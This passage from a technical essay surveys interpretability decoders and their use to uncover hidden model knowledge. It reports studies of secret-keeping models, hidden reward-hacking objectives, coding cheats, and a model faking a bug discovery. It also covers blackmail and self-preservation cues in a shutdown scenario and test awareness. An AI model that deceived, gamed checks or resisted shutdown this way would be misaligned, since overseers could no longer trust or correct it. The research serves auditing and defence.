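Both lenses are now routine tools. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports that the logit lens decodes middle layers with 5% to 8% accuracy, while a learned lens reaches 30% to 36%. When a model completed the "best of times" line with "worst", the tuned lens revealed the relevant computation six layers earlier than the logit lens did.

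People outside the field have used these lenses too. After a workshop in which thirteen philosophy graduate students tried the logit lens on Llama-3.1-8B, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) built a browser tool around it, described in *PatchLens*. One student gave the model the pairs "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress" and then "pilot:". "Steward" ranked high at several middle layers, but the final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

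Recent papers usually warn that the lenses, like probes, may recover information that the model never uses. Barez and colleagues call both lenses correlational for this reason. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) likewise treats lens results as a measure of how accessible a prediction is at a layer, not of how much that layer causes it. The tuned lens can also hide intermediate steps, because each translator is trained to imitate the final output and can skip ahead to it. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that it skips more steps than the logit lens does. The newer Jacobian lens instead decodes a hidden state by its average effect on later outputs.

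### Models trained to keep a word secret

A good way to test whether a lens can reveal something a model leaves out of its text is to use a model with a known secret. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) based such a test on Taboo, a board game in which a player describes a word without saying it. They trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, each on conversations about a different word. In each conversation, the assistant gives hints, and the user asks for more or guesses wrongly. The word never appears in the training conversations or the prompt, so the model has to infer it from the hints.

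They then asked each model for hints and applied the logit lens at layer 32, where the secret word often had a high probability. They averaged each token's probability over the whole response, left out tokens that the response contained, and took the highest one or five as guesses. They compared this with several methods that use only text:

| Method | Secret found in at least one of ten tries | Tries that succeeded |
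|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial prompts | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Completing "My secret word is", no game first | 15% | 2% |
| Completing "My secret word is", after three turns | 70% | 57.5% |
| Another model guessing from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, top token | 35% | 16.5% |
| Logit lens, top five tokens | 75% | 35% |

The lens did much better than asking the model directly, but guessing from the model's hints worked best. A second model, Gemma 3 12B, identified 19 of the 20 words this way. The lens therefore revealed little that a reader could not have worked out from the text. Cywiński and colleagues do not expect guessing from hints to work on a model hiding something more complex, such as an objective.

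In October 2025, a larger study separated the two sources of information better. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of models:

- Taboo models, as before, with the words "gold", "moon" and "flag"
- a version of Llama 3.3 70B that follows an encoded instruction in its prompt, such as to reply in Polish, and refuses to reveal it
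- models that answer as if they know the user's gender but deny knowing it

An earlier draft of this study overstated the lens's performance. Its Taboo models were trained only on the game, so their hidden states were always biased towards the secret. For the final version, the researchers added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. The May models were trained without this addition, so the lens results in the table above may also be too high.

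A smaller language model, the *auditor*, then had to guess the secret from one exchange with the model, with or without extra information. In some exchanges the user made an ordinary request, and in others tried to force the model to reveal the secret. The table gives the auditor's success rate for words and genders. For instructions, it gives a score out of 100 for how similar the best of five guesses was to the true instruction.

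| What the auditor received | Word, ordinary | Instruction, ordinary | Gender, ordinary | Word, forced | Instruction, forced | Gender, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange only | 42 | 24 | 52 | 1 | 13 | 50 |
| Also logit lens tokens | 84 | 19 | 68 | 4 | 21 | 66 |
| Also tokens closest to the hidden state | 85 | 49 | 56 | 3 | 52 | 58 |
| Also a completed confession | – | – | – | 4 | 96 | 95 |

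For the last row, the researchers wrote the start of a reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish it. This easily beat the lens for instructions and genders. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation worked slightly better still, perhaps because training had tied the secrecy to the assistant's role. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) applies similar methods to censored models, which were not built to keep secrets for an experiment.

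The gender results are the best evidence that a lens can reveal information missing from the model's text. When a user asked for their own gender, the model usually refused to answer, and the auditor did no better than chance at guessing it from the refusal. Tokens from the lens raised the auditor's success rate to 66%. Descriptions from *sparse autoencoders*, a different method that splits hidden states into features, raised it to 87%.

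In the Taboo experiments, the lens worked best when the model was generating text that depended on its secret word. It doubled the auditor's success while the model was giving hints, but hardly helped when the model refused. A model can refuse without using the secret, so the word is often missing from the hidden states as well as the output.

Both studies took their hidden states from responses that the models had written, not from fixed inputs, which matters for a rule against sampling. A single forward pass over a finished response can recover the same hidden states, but the model still had to write that response first. Neither study tested whether the lens finds the word in a pass over hints that a person wrote.

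The completed confessions also break such a rule, though less badly than they seem to. Researchers write the prefix in advance, and if the secret is a single word, the first next-token distribution after "My secret is:" may already favour it. In that case, the final logits would reveal more than the middle layers.

### Answers that later layers override

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) studied a case where models that weren't trained to hide anything seem to lose a correct answer on the way to the output. They asked models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families how often a letter occurs in a word, for example how many times "i" occurs in "distribution". The correct answer was always one, two or three, and they took each prediction from a single forward pass. Most of the models did about as well as random guessing, and the Qwen and Gemma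 models nearly always answered "1".

Linear probes trained on the hidden states did much better. At the last token of the word, they identified the correct count more than 80% of the time at most layers, on words not seen in training. They did so even when the model went on to give the wrong count. At the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, accuracy was lower but still well above chance.

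Datta and colleagues then used the logit lens to track the gap between the probabilities of the model's eventual answer and the correct answer. The gap widened in the last layers. The final layer raised the probability of the model's default answer by about 30% in Qwen2.5-3B and about 7% in Llama-3.2-3B. Larger and chat-trained models showed the same pattern.

The probes, which were trained on correct labels, found the correct count. The lens showed only a wrong answer pulling ahead. That answer had to pull ahead at some point, because the researchers had picked only examples with a wrong final answer. The gap also widens whether the correct answer loses probability or the wrong one gains it, so a widening gap alone doesn't show that the model suppressed the correct answer. *Activation patching*, which copies part of a network's activity from one run into another, gives more direct evidence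 of suppression. In Qwen2.5-3B, the researchers copied in the activity of one final-layer attention head from a run that favoured the correct answer, and this made the correct answer less likely.

In other experiments, Belrose and colleagues gave models a few worked examples with wrong answers, followed by a new question. For most models and tasks, applying the tuned lens to some earlier layer gave more accurate answers than the final output. In three models, accuracy peaked in the early layers and fell to chance by the last one, apparently because the later layers followed the bad examples.

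The same can happen to answers about the model's own state. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers insert a vector for some concept into a model's hidden states and ask the model whether it detects anything. Under the logit lens, signs of detection appear in the middle layers and drop sharply in the final ones. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports similar suppression for 821 concepts in a Qwen model, on trials where the model denied detecting anything. Nobody knows the cause yet. *Latent Introspection* suggests that training on human feedback may discourage claims of detection, that such claims may be rare in the text that models learn from, or that the question is so unusual that the model defaults to "no".

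### Whose statement a lens reading is

One can regard a lens reading as a draft that the model computed and then replaced. The logit lens makes this plausible because it uses only the model's own unembedding matrix, and its reading is the output the model would give if the remaining layers added nothing. But those layers always add something, and the model never multiplies its layer-24 hidden state by that matrix. On the opposite view, the statement therefore comes from the decoder, and the model supplies only the numbers.

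The content clearly comes from the model, not the decoder. Cywiński and colleagues repeated their October experiment with lens tokens from the original Gemma and Llama models, before the secret training. These tokens did not help the auditor identify genders, and they cut its success with Taboo words from 42% to 19%, whereas tokens from the trained models raised it to 84%. The difference must come from what the trained models had learned.

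*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) provides similar evidence for the tuned lens. The test sequences came from a simple random process whose true next-token probabilities are known. The tuned lens was trained only to imitate the model's final output, so it could not have learned the true probabilities from its training target. Yet its readings at middle layers were closer to those probabilities than the final output was.

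However, the words read from a hidden state depend heavily on the decoder. For models with an encoded instruction, logit lens tokens lowered the auditor's score from 24 to 19 in ordinary exchanges, while comparing the hidden state with the model's table of token vectors raised it to 49. If the hidden state contained a draft in words, two ways of reading it should not have differed so much.

The top word also may not show how the hidden state affects the model's output. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the prompt is about the Eiffel Tower, and the lens reading for the word "Tower" at layer 20 ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. Copying that hidden state into a prompt about the city of the Colosseum changes the model's prediction from "Rome" to "Paris".

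Sometimes a hidden state affects the answer even though the answer can't be decoded from it with the lens. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, took the average difference between a model's hidden states with and without worked examples of a task, such as giving antonyms. Adding this vector to the hidden state often made the model do the task. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, this steering worked even though the logit lens did not reveal the answer at any layer. In only 3 did the lens reveal the answer when steering failed. A simplified tuned lens closed just 1 of 14 such gaps between steering and decoding. The comparison is a little unfair to the lens, because steering usually counted as successful if the correct answer appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, while the lens had to reveal the answer's first token at one position. Even so, failure to decode an answer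 with the lens is poor evidence that the model lacks the information.

A lens reading is most likely to reflect what the model itself computes when an intervention confirms it. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, studied small transformers that run the same three layers repeatedly to follow a chain of relations between entities. In one type, the logit lens decoded the correct intermediate entity after every repetition. In another, the entities appeared one after another along the input. The researchers then replaced a hidden state early in the chain with one from a run that had started from a different entity. In 73% of cases, the final answer was the one that followed from the replacement. The tokens that the lens displayed therefore stood for results that the model later used.

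No one has done such a test on "million", so calling it a draft remains a reasonable guess. Draft or not, it is the model's content, and a researcher can learn something from it that zero-temperature text would not have revealed. "Million" and the comma are successive guesses for the same position and do not form a message together, so this is not yet composition. The looped models come closer, because each entity depends on the one before and the lens makes the whole chain readable without sampling.

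The secret-keeping experiments also give no sign that the lens readings are addressed to anyone. Training changed what the Taboo models wrote to their users, but it did not reward or penalise any particular reading at layer 32. The secret word appeared there because the models needed it to produce their hints.

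## Newer decoders that show unspoken words and whole sentences

The logit lens and the tuned lens treat a hidden state as an unfinished prediction of the next token. But a model can hold information at one position that it uses only much later in the text, and this information may hardly affect the next token. In 2026, Anthropic published two decoders that can find it. The Jacobian lens lists words that a hidden state makes the model more likely to output, either immediately or later. Natural language autoencoders turn a hidden state into several paragraphs of prose. A second model writes that prose by sampling, so a rule against sampling must consider where the second model comes from.

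### How the Jacobian lens works

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) built the lens from derivatives, which measure how much an output changes relative to a very small change in an input. If raising one number in a middle-layer hidden state by 0.01 raises one number in the final hidden state, five tokens later, by 0.03, the derivative is 3. In a model as wide as GPT-2 XL, both hidden states have 1,600 numbers, so there are 2.56 million such derivatives, which form a square table called the *Jacobian matrix*.

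For each layer, the method has four steps:

1. Run the model on a text of 128 tokens.
2. For each position, compute the Jacobian matrices that link its hidden state at this layer to the final hidden states at the same position and at all later ones.
3. Average the matrices over all positions and over a thousand texts similar to the model's training data.
4. To decode a hidden state, multiply it by the average matrix, rescale the result and apply the unembedding matrix.

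In symbols, the average matrix for layer $\ell$ and the scores that it gives are

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{text},\,t,\,t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right] \qquad z_\ell^{\text{J}} = W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

where $t$ is the position of the hidden state and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, the result is the logit lens.

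A Jacobian matrix from a single text would reflect how the model uses the hidden state in that particular text. Averaging the matrices over many unrelated texts leaves mostly the hidden state's general tendency to make certain words more likely.

Because the average includes later positions, a high score does not mean the word is about to appear. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which he wrote at Anthropic's request. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model retrieves facts about Jordan, including basketball, as soon as it reaches his surname, even though "basketball" is an unlikely next word there. Nanda also notes that versions of the lens limited to a single position scored only slightly better than the logit lens in Anthropic's tests. Most of the measured improvement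 therefore comes from the later positions.

The Jacobian lens is worse than both older lenses at predicting the model's next token. Gurnee and colleagues count this as an advantage, because they want to see the steps before the answer. One of their prompts has the answer "red" and requires the model to first identify Mars as the subject. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards. The logit lens also found "Mars", but gave meaningless fragments at earlier layers.

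Outsiders have seen a similar difference in a much smaller model. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the Hugging Face website, applies both lenses to the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26, while the Jacobian lens shows "spiders" at layer 21 and ranks it first at layers 22 to 24.

Anthropic researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to "Count to five and introspect deeply," and the model only counted to five. In the lens readings, "halfway" and "done" tracked its progress, although neither word was in the prompt or the output. Words such as "thoughts", "AI", "claude" and "consciousness" also ranked near the top. In the last few layers, the next token of the count replaced these words.

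### Swapping and removing words

Gurnee and colleagues altered the hidden states to test whether the model uses the words the lens shows. The lens gives each token a direction. To swap "spider" for "ant", they measure how much of the hidden state lies along each token's direction, exchange the two amounts, and let the forward pass continue. Sonnet 4.5 normally completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. After the swap it answers 6, though neither the prompt nor the answer names either animal.

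They repeated this with 50 prompts that require an unstated intermediate step. Swapping the intermediate word for a random alternative produced the answer that matched the new word in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps of the intermediate word took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate word before it has worked out the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the direction for "spider" overlaps with the one for "8", in which case the swap would just insert a new answer.

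Some kinds of words are much easier to swap than others. In 192 trials, the researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another in questions about them, such as what the capital of France is. The answer changed as intended in 76 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, swaps worked for countries 42 times out of 48 but never for numbers. Either Claude handles small numbers in some other way, or the directions for number tokens do not match the ones it uses.

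The lens captures only a small part of a hidden state. In the middle layers, about 25 lens directions are noticeably active at a time, and together they explain at most 10% of the variation. Yet multi-step answers seem to depend mostly on this small part. For 90 prompts, Gurnee and colleagues found a vector for each intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into a part that 25 lens directions can reproduce and a remainder. Swapping the lens part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they also stopped the remainder from affecting the concept's lens directions later in the pass, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%.

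Removing the words also affects some tasks much more than others. Gurnee and colleagues erased the ten most active lens directions at every position, sparing tokens that the model was already likely to output next. At the strongest setting, accuracy fell almost to zero on two-step questions but barely changed on multiple-choice tests and sentiment classification. Accuracy on maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out a chain of thought than when it answered directly. The researchers think this is because a model that writes down the steps doesn't have to hold them in these directions. If so, the lens can reveal some of the intermediate results that a chain of thought would contain, without any sampling.

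The lens cannot reveal all of a model's processing, because some of it bypasses the words the lens reads. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while Claude was processing a Spanish passage, Claude identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in it. But when asked to continue the passage, Claude still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens readings in both cases but affected only some of the answers.

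### What the lens found in audits

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to several of the tests for dangerous behaviour that Anthropic runs on its models before release. In one, Sonnet 4.5 manages a company's email and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The lens showed "leverage" and "scandal" as the model read about the affair, and "threat", "survival" and "preservation" at the shutdown notice. It also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. The lens gave all these readings while the model was reading emails that people had prepared, before it had written anything.

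When the researchers then erased the directions for "fake", "fictional" and related words, the share of responses in which the model described the scenario as a test fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 responses to 13. In most responses the model still refused on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour did not depend entirely on recognising the test.

Nanda finds the readings persuasive but considers this experiment confounded. Erasing the direction for "fake" may simply make the model less likely to write the word, and the model will probably continue differently if it has not written that it is in a test. He still expects some real effect, because the unaltered model never attempted blackmail even when it did not mention a test.

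The lens also revealed information about responses that the model had already begun. After failing to find a bug in a piece of software, Opus 4.6 decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" where the model changed course and "fake" at the verb "add", before the model had written any word related to deception. When Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results about Anthropic, it ignored them in its reply. The lens readings within those results included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model took them for a *prompt injection*, an attempt to manipulate it through text that it reads.

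Gurnee and colleagues also tried the lens on models deliberately trained to have flaws. One had learned to exploit supposed errors in *reward models*, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. At the start of this model's responses, the lens ranked "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 words, even for questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the hidden objective, and the logit lens did not show either word in the flawed model.

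Another model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The researchers gave it 40 ordinary coding requests and began each reply for it with the word "I". At that word, the lens often showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", but it showed almost no such words for a comparison model that had not learned to cheat. The lens could therefore reveal a trained disposition from text the model had not written. Nanda is less impressed by this case because he suspects this sort of misalignment is easy to detect anyway.

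The lens can show an objection that sampled text would almost never reveal. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and lower food costs, then started its reply for it by picking the option it disliked. Right after that choice, "BUT" in capitals appeared strongly in the lens readings. The model went on to argue for that option in 88% of cases, and in most of the rest it stopped.

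### Training what a model would say if interrupted

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes such words as what Claude is thinking but not saying. However, the lens finds them through their effect on the model's output. If the model reasons with the same directions it uses for speech, changing what it would say if asked should also change its behavior when it isn't asked.

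Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction with *counterfactual reflection training*. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 work on ten thousand tasks, cut each transcript off at a random turn, and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model answered with the help of twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should behave. The researchers then removed the principles and trained the model only on its answers, not on its actions in the tasks.

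In the later tests, nobody interrupted the model or asked it to reflect. The first test used 27 transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug, and the model had to write a progress report. The second used 100 role-plays with hidden instructions to deceive the user, for example by exaggerating a legal risk to earn higher fees. Another model graded the responses from 0 (honest) to 1 (dishonest). The researchers also repeated both tests after erasing the lens directions for words related to ethics and reflection.

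| Model | Invented bug | Same, words erased | Deceptive role | Same, words erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reflection training | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| After reflection training | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The training made the model much more honest in situations where it was never asked to reflect. Words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" also became more prominent in the lens readings before the model began to respond.

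The lower scores alone are weak evidence for the lens. Ten thousand examples of honest reflection might make a model more honest for many reasons, and Nanda says that various theories of how language models work could have motivated the experiment. Erasing the words gives more specific evidence. In the test with invented bugs, it undid most of the improvement and had no effect on the original model. In the role-plays, it also made the original model more deceptive, so part of that reversal may be unrelated to the training. At least in the test with invented bugs, words that the model had learned to use when answering a question also influenced its behaviour when the question wasn't asked.

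### Limits of the lens and attempts to reproduce it

Each lens direction belongs to a single token, so the lens can show "prompt" and "injection" but not the phrase "prompt injection", and "blackmail" appears only as "black" because Claude's vocabulary splits it. A reading is also an unordered collection, so it may contain "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model relates them. In roughly the first third of the network, the readings are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether they do and the lens fails to read it. Even in the middle layers, some readings make no sense to them.

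They therefore do not treat a reading that shows no harmful plan as proof that the model has none. A plan's key concept may have no single-token name, or the model may have been trained on a behaviour so heavily that it no longer represents these words internally when producing it.

Nanda is convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives approximate access to it. He recommends using the lens to suggest explanations of odd behaviour, but not to confirm them, and expects many false alarms. With two students, he repeated parts of the study on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba. The experiments on translation and misspelled words worked, but those on poetry and arithmetic did not, perhaps because the model is weaker or because of mistakes in the replication. In questions with an unstated intermediate step, swapping the answer always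 worked better than swapping the intermediate word, which leaves open whether Qwen used the intermediate word.

The replication also produced a new finding about Qwen, whose vocabulary has single tokens for some whole Chinese phrases. On ambiguous sentences, such as puns and crossword clues, the lens showed phrase tokens meaning "what does it mean". Pushing hidden states away from these tokens made Qwen miss puns more often, though Nanda calls the results preliminary.

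One reader replied to the review by testing the lens on a smaller Qwen model that had learned to follow hints without mentioning them. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting this, against 0.690 for a method that only counts words in the transcript. The reader had required a larger advantage in advance. The reader also reported that the lens performed at about chance on control examples with nothing to find, so it did not produce the false alarms Nanda expected. But it was not clearly better than reading the text.

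Gurnee and colleagues have tried to extend the lens to phrases. Their *oracle lens* uses a fine-tuned model to propose short phrases and a second model to turn each phrase into a direction. The method then checks how well a combination of these directions reproduces the hidden state. In the blackmail test, one of its readings at the timestamp of the shutdown email was "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". Text sampled from the original model at the same point was only "2 hours ago", so it would not have revealed what the decoder showed there. However, phrases are harder to attribute to the original model than single words, because a trained model proposes them.

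### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, had described a method for producing longer explanations two months earlier. It uses two further language models. The *verbalizer* turns a hidden state into text, and the *reconstructor* tries to recover the hidden state from that text alone. They train together in a loop:

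1. Run the model under study on a text and record a hidden state $h$, usually from a layer about two thirds of the way through.
2. Give the verbalizer a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector, with $h$ in place of one token's vector.
3. Sample an explanation from the verbalizer, token by token, at temperature 1.
4. Give only the explanation to the reconstructor, which outputs its estimate $\hat{h}$.
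5. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the error $\|h-\hat{h}\|^2$, and reward the verbalizer for explanations that lead to a small error.

The researchers measure success by comparing the average error with the error from always guessing the average hidden state:

$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average error}}{\text{error of guessing the average}}$$

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the score is 0.7. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

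This reward doesn't require the explanations to be true, or even readable. The two models could learn a private code that carries the information in meaningless text. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the scores went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training the verbalizer on ordinary summaries and penalising large departures from its earlier behaviour. To check the finished models for a code, they paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points or translated them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse on the altered versions, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

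### Tests with known answers

Explanations of a hidden state are hard to check because usually nobody knows everything the state contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five tests in which they could predict some of that information, such as a user's occupation implied by the text. Explanations for three Claude models got better at revealing this information as training went on, though some gains were small. In a classification test, the verbalizer for Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%. The tests show that the explanations track real information, but they don't show that an auditor needs the explanations to get it, because a model that could read the original text would do well on all five tests.

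A stronger test is to change an explanation and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. In one experiment, instructions to Opus 4.6 contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and a user then asked for an odd number. The model answered 42 without mentioning the reward, but the verbalizer's explanations did mention it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in these explanations and passed the old and new versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's hidden state at a single token of the instructions. After this change, the model gave odd numbers much more often than after a random change of the same kind. The edit contained no odd number for the model to repeat, so the explanation had apparently captured something the model used to choose its answer. The original behaviour is fragile, though, and did not reappear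 when the researchers used Anthropic's public interface.

### What the explanations added to audits

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, it replied in Russian to a user who wrote about drinking vodka late at night. The explanations referred to Russian even before the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. They therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language.

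They also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without mentioning it. They took 50 random tokens from the model's response in each transcript and flagged the transcript if the explanation for any of those tokens referred to a test. This flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its text. The method also flagged two of 50 transcripts of real programming work, both about designing evaluations. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic lowered the flagging rate or left it unchanged. But the true rate of recognition is unknown, and in the blackmail test the explanations showed recognition less often than the model's own text did.

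Another test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the hidden objective of exploiting errors in reward models, described above. The model had learned about these errors from invented documents, including a fictional study from Oxford. An AI auditor with access to the explanations could find the cause of the model's behaviour without seeing any of its training data, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible. Some explanations mentioned the Oxford study by name.

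Gurnee and colleagues later compared the two decoders by giving an AI auditor either explanations or Jacobian lens readings for six transcripts. The lens did about as well as the explanations on four transcripts, but worse on the Russian reply (6.0 out of 10 against 9.9) and the even-number case (4.5 against 10). The comparison favours the explanations, because the researchers had used them to decide what the correct findings were. But the lower scores are also consistent with the limits of single words, since "reward" alone does not show how the model interpreted the reward.

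### Invented details

The explanations often contain false statements about the text the model is reading. For a text about Korean royal history, one explanation named a historical source that does not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations. The false statements were usually still related to the topic, much as T5 replaced Steinbeck with Salinger when it reconstructed a prompt.

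Training did not noticeably reduce the rate of false statements. Removing a true statement from an explanation hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual statement was true. Comparing the explanations of neighbouring tokens is more useful, because statements that recur in several explanations are more likely to be true. All these checks concern statements about the input text, which researchers can verify by reading it. They have no such text to check against when an explanation describes what the model believes or intends.

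Karvonen and colleagues introduced *activation oracles* in December 2025. These models receive a hidden state together with a question, such as "What language is this text in?", and are trained on examples with known answers. Researchers can ask about whatever interests them, but the question itself can suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question changed scores by up to 10%. One oracle, when asked why a model had answered a question about bypassing electronic locks as it did, made up a story about memorable brand names. A verbalizer gets the same prompt every time, so the prompt can't hint at a particular answer. If a verbalizer mentions Russian, that is better evidence than an oracle's "yes" to a question about Russian.

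### Who writes the explanation

The Jacobian lens is compatible with a rule against sampling because no word in a reading goes back into the model as input. Building the lens requires derivatives as well as forward passes, but the researchers can compute the derivatives once, on texts chosen in advance. Each reading then takes a forward pass and one matrix multiplication per layer.

A verbalizer generates about 500 tokens of text for each hidden state, and each token depends on the ones before. A rule that forbids sampling from the model under study, but not from other models, would permit this if the verbalizer counts as a different model. That is doubtful, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start both the verbalizer and the reconstructor as copies of the model under study. For the largest Claude models, they typically used a version from earlier in training, which is still closely related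 to the model under study.

An unmodified copy produces nonsense when it receives a hidden state instead of a token. The researchers therefore first trained the copy on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of each text. As a result, an explanation reflects the hidden state, what the copy had already learned, and how Opus 4.5 imagined a model's thoughts would sound. In the blackmail test, one explanation for Opus 4.6 contained the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Because of the copy's training, the first-person wording is not good evidence that Opus 4.6 itself had formed such a sentence.

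The verbalizer's own knowledge makes the audit of the hidden objective harder to interpret. Its training on explanations didn't include the invented documents, but it started as a copy of a model that had learned from them. It could have named the Oxford study because the hidden state contained the name, or because the hidden state contained only information about reward models and the verbalizer filled in the rest from what it had already learned. The name would help an auditor in either case.

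Researchers could separate these possibilities by starting the verbalizer from a version of the model that never saw the documents. This may be feasible, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw verbalizers work well across different fine-tuned versions of a model, although they did not study this carefully. It would also be safer if the model under study might be hostile. A verbalizer copied from a hostile model may keep some of its aims, and researchers trying to avoid reading free text from that model would be reading free text from its copy.

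Training does not reward the verbalizer for misleading human readers, because its reward depends on the reconstructor and not on them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbalizer may therefore be honest about a hidden state even if the original model would lie. But rewarding accurate reconstruction does not necessarily remove a tendency to mislead that the copy already had, and the false statements show that an explanation can contain much that the reconstruction does not need. An explanation is ordinary generated text, written by a modified copy of the model that the rule was supposed to keep silent.

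## How probabilities on chosen texts can be turned back into text

A researcher who can freely choose a model's inputs can use its probabilities to reconstruct what it would have written. This weakens the apparent safety advantage of reading probabilities over reading a verbalizer's prose, which is that neither the model nor a copy of it writes anything. A ban on sampling does little to prevent such reconstruction unless it also limits how researchers choose the texts they run.

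### Typing in the top token

A lab that bans only sampling does not stop a researcher from sampling by hand. The researcher can type the model's top token at the end of the input, run the model again, and repeat. Starting from "My grandma makes the best apple", they might add "pie", then "in", then "the". After $n$ forward passes, they have the same $n$ tokens that the model would have generated at zero temperature.

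Only rounding can make the two texts differ, and both would still be the model's. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues point out in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023) that tiny numerical differences between two ways of running a model can change a single token, after which the texts may diverge widely.

If the lab reveals only which of two texts has the higher probability, the researcher can still find the top token, though more slowly, by comparing candidate tokens in pairs. With GPT-2's vocabulary, 50,256 comparisons are enough.

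Restricting the prompts doesn't solve the problem either. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) approximated what a model would write after one prompt by combining its logits on other prompts, some of which were nonsense. Their predictions were closer to the model's real ones than an earlier training checkpoint's predictions were. However, their method adds each new token to the end of all the other prompts before the next step, so a rule that allowed the nonsense prompts but not the added tokens would have stopped it after one token.

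### Scoring a text that someone else wrote

A stricter rule might hide the top token and let the model score only texts that people or other programs have written. For a prompt $x$ and an answer with the tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the score is the logarithm of the answer's probability:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p(y_j \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})$$

Taking logarithms turns the chain rule, the earlier product for the probability of a whole text, into this sum. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) notes that a single forward pass gives all the terms. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) calls this procedure by its common name, *teacher forcing*.

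Suppose the prompt is "My grandma makes the best apple" and the two candidate endings are "pie." and "cake.", with made-up probabilities for the full stops:

| Ending | First token | Full stop | Product | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pie. | 0.844 | 0.40 | 0.338 | −0.24 − 1.32 = −1.57 |
| cake. | 0.114 | 0.50 | 0.057 | −3.13 − 1.00 = −4.13 |

The first ending is about six times as likely as the second. Every additional token lowers the sum, so raw scores favour short answers. According to *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026), evaluators can divide the score by the answer's length in characters, or subtract the score the answer gets without the question. The subtraction helps with common phrases that would otherwise score well after any question.

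The model proposes no words in this setup, so the scores may seem harmless. But engineers use exactly these scores to generate text.

### Speculative sampling

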